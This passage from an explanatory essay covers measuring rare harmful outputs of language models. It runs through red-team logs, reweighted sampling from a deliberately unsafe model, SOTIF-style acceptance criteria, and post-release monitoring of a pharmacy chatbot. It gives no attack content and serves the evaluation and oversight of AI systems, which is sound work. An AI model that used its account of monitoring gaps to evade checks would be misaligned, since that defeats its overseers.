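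Several newer methods make rare failures more common in testing and then weight the results to correct for this, just as driving tests in rain count for less because rain is rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that learns which versions of school mathematics problems a model gets wrong, tests those more often, and weights the results back to the original mix. Among models that all solved more than 99.9% of the problems, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. This weighting works for problems made from templates, because testers know how likely each input is, but it hardly works for questions customers type.

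Other methods estimate how often a single prompt leads to a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the original. This method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 responses from the original model would contain no failure about 95% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model and puts more effort into partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of even smaller probabilities, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Accuracy matters because underestimates can hide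 a real danger and overestimates waste the auditors' time. For the pharmacy, these methods could show how often the fever question leads to a harmful response, but not how many customers ask it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for severe responses and estimate their probability. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, create similar prompts and repeat. If they keep a tenth in each of three rounds, and 30% of the final prompts produce responses beyond a set severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. They needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. But a program assembles these prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers state that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs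 in real use. The figures are useful for comparing two models on the same artificial prompts.

### Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Estimating risk from a failure rate also requires considering how many people use the system and what a failure does to them. Suppose the pharmacy and a large chatbot have both shown that fewer than 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, and that one harmful response in 500 injures someone. The chatbot, with 10 million prompts a day, could injure two people a day, while the pharmacy, with 2,000 questions a day, could injure one person in about seven years.

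No test can determine whether one injury in seven years is acceptable. The pharmacy needs an acceptance criterion, preferably one that also protects particular groups, such as small children. It also needs someone responsible for the decision, whom Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the risk owner. This person either accepts the remaining risk or pays for further measures. Under a British principle, the owner may stop adding measures when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

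According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check an AI developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Companies' frameworks for handling severe risks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power.

Attacks require a separate argument about what an attacker could gain, how much effort the attack would take and whether anyone would notice it. For the worst dangers, multiplying probability by severity may not help. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that if the harm is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. A red-team result can show that such a danger deserves attention, but a decision to accept the danger would need a different justification.

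### What SOTIF would add to a red-team report

A red-team report usually describes the attacks and how many succeeded. In a SOTIF-style report, the pharmacy would add six entries:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Domain of use | Customers' questions about 40 non-prescription medicines in five languages. Questions about pregnancy go to a pharmacist |
| Acceptance criterion, set before testing | At most one wrong dose per 10,000 dose questions, and at most one per 1,000 for any group of patients |
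| Log of kinds of trigger | "Age missing" or "two products with the same ingredient", each with its severity, repair and retest |
| Stopping rule | Search until two weeks bring no new kind of trigger, then freeze the application and test a random sample of fixed size |
| Monitoring after release | A pharmacist investigates every complaint and reads 200 random chats a week |
| Renewal | New tests whenever the model, its instructions or the range of medicines changes |

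A red-team log should count kinds of trigger rather than harmful responses, because 500 responses may come from only three weaknesses. Feakins, Habli and Morgan recommend similar hazard logs, in which a company records each hazard and who has to reduce it. They note that AI developers already publish much of the material for such logs in their evaluations and the reports that accompany new models.

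As with a car, only the random sample shows how often the application fails. With 30,000 dose questions, the application passes the overall criterion only if it makes no mistakes. If the team expects an occasional mistake, it should plan for about 47,400 questions and allow one mistake. Each group of patients needs at least 3,000 questions of its own. At 2,000 dose questions a day, the pharmacy could collect 30,000 in about two weeks. But two weeks in July would include few of the winter's questions about fever, so a sample from the whole year would be better.

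Reading 200 random chats a week will reveal common failures quickly but very few rare ones. The pharmacist would see a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 chats about once every 50 weeks. Complaints and automatic dose checks therefore have to find most of the rare failures, and the random chats show what those checks miss.

Red-team results have to be renewed while a model is in use, even if no new model has replaced it. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next, possibly because OpenAI had changed the instructions. A pharmacy that rents its model also has to know when the supplier changes it, and could require notice in the contract. Otherwise, it might go on citing tests of a model that its customers no longer use.

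### The danger of false confidence

A report with a criterion, a log and a confidence level looks like the product of a mature engineering discipline, even if the sample is poor and the grader unreliable. Readers may also think that the pharmacy complies with ISO 21448, which covers only road vehicles. Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety", and Feakins, Habli and Morgan see a risk that safety cases for AI will become another example. They discuss a similar criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

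They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the start of development onwards, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to confirmatory safety cases. This describes good practice correctly, but it does not stop a company from completing a safety case as a formality the week before a launch. A red team whose boss hints that the defenders should win can produce a tidy log as easily as an honest team can.

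The stronger reply is that the form makes some false claims easier to detect. Anyone who wants to derive a rate in ordinary use from 10,000 attacks has to state where the prompts came from, and a reader can then see that the testers chose them. A dated criterion is hard to relax after the results are in. An auditor can draw a second random sample and grade it again.

All of this depends on someone outside the company having access to the records and time to check them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised audits. Until that changes, the form will probably be more useful to companies that want to find their own mistakes than to members of the public trying to judge companies that don't.
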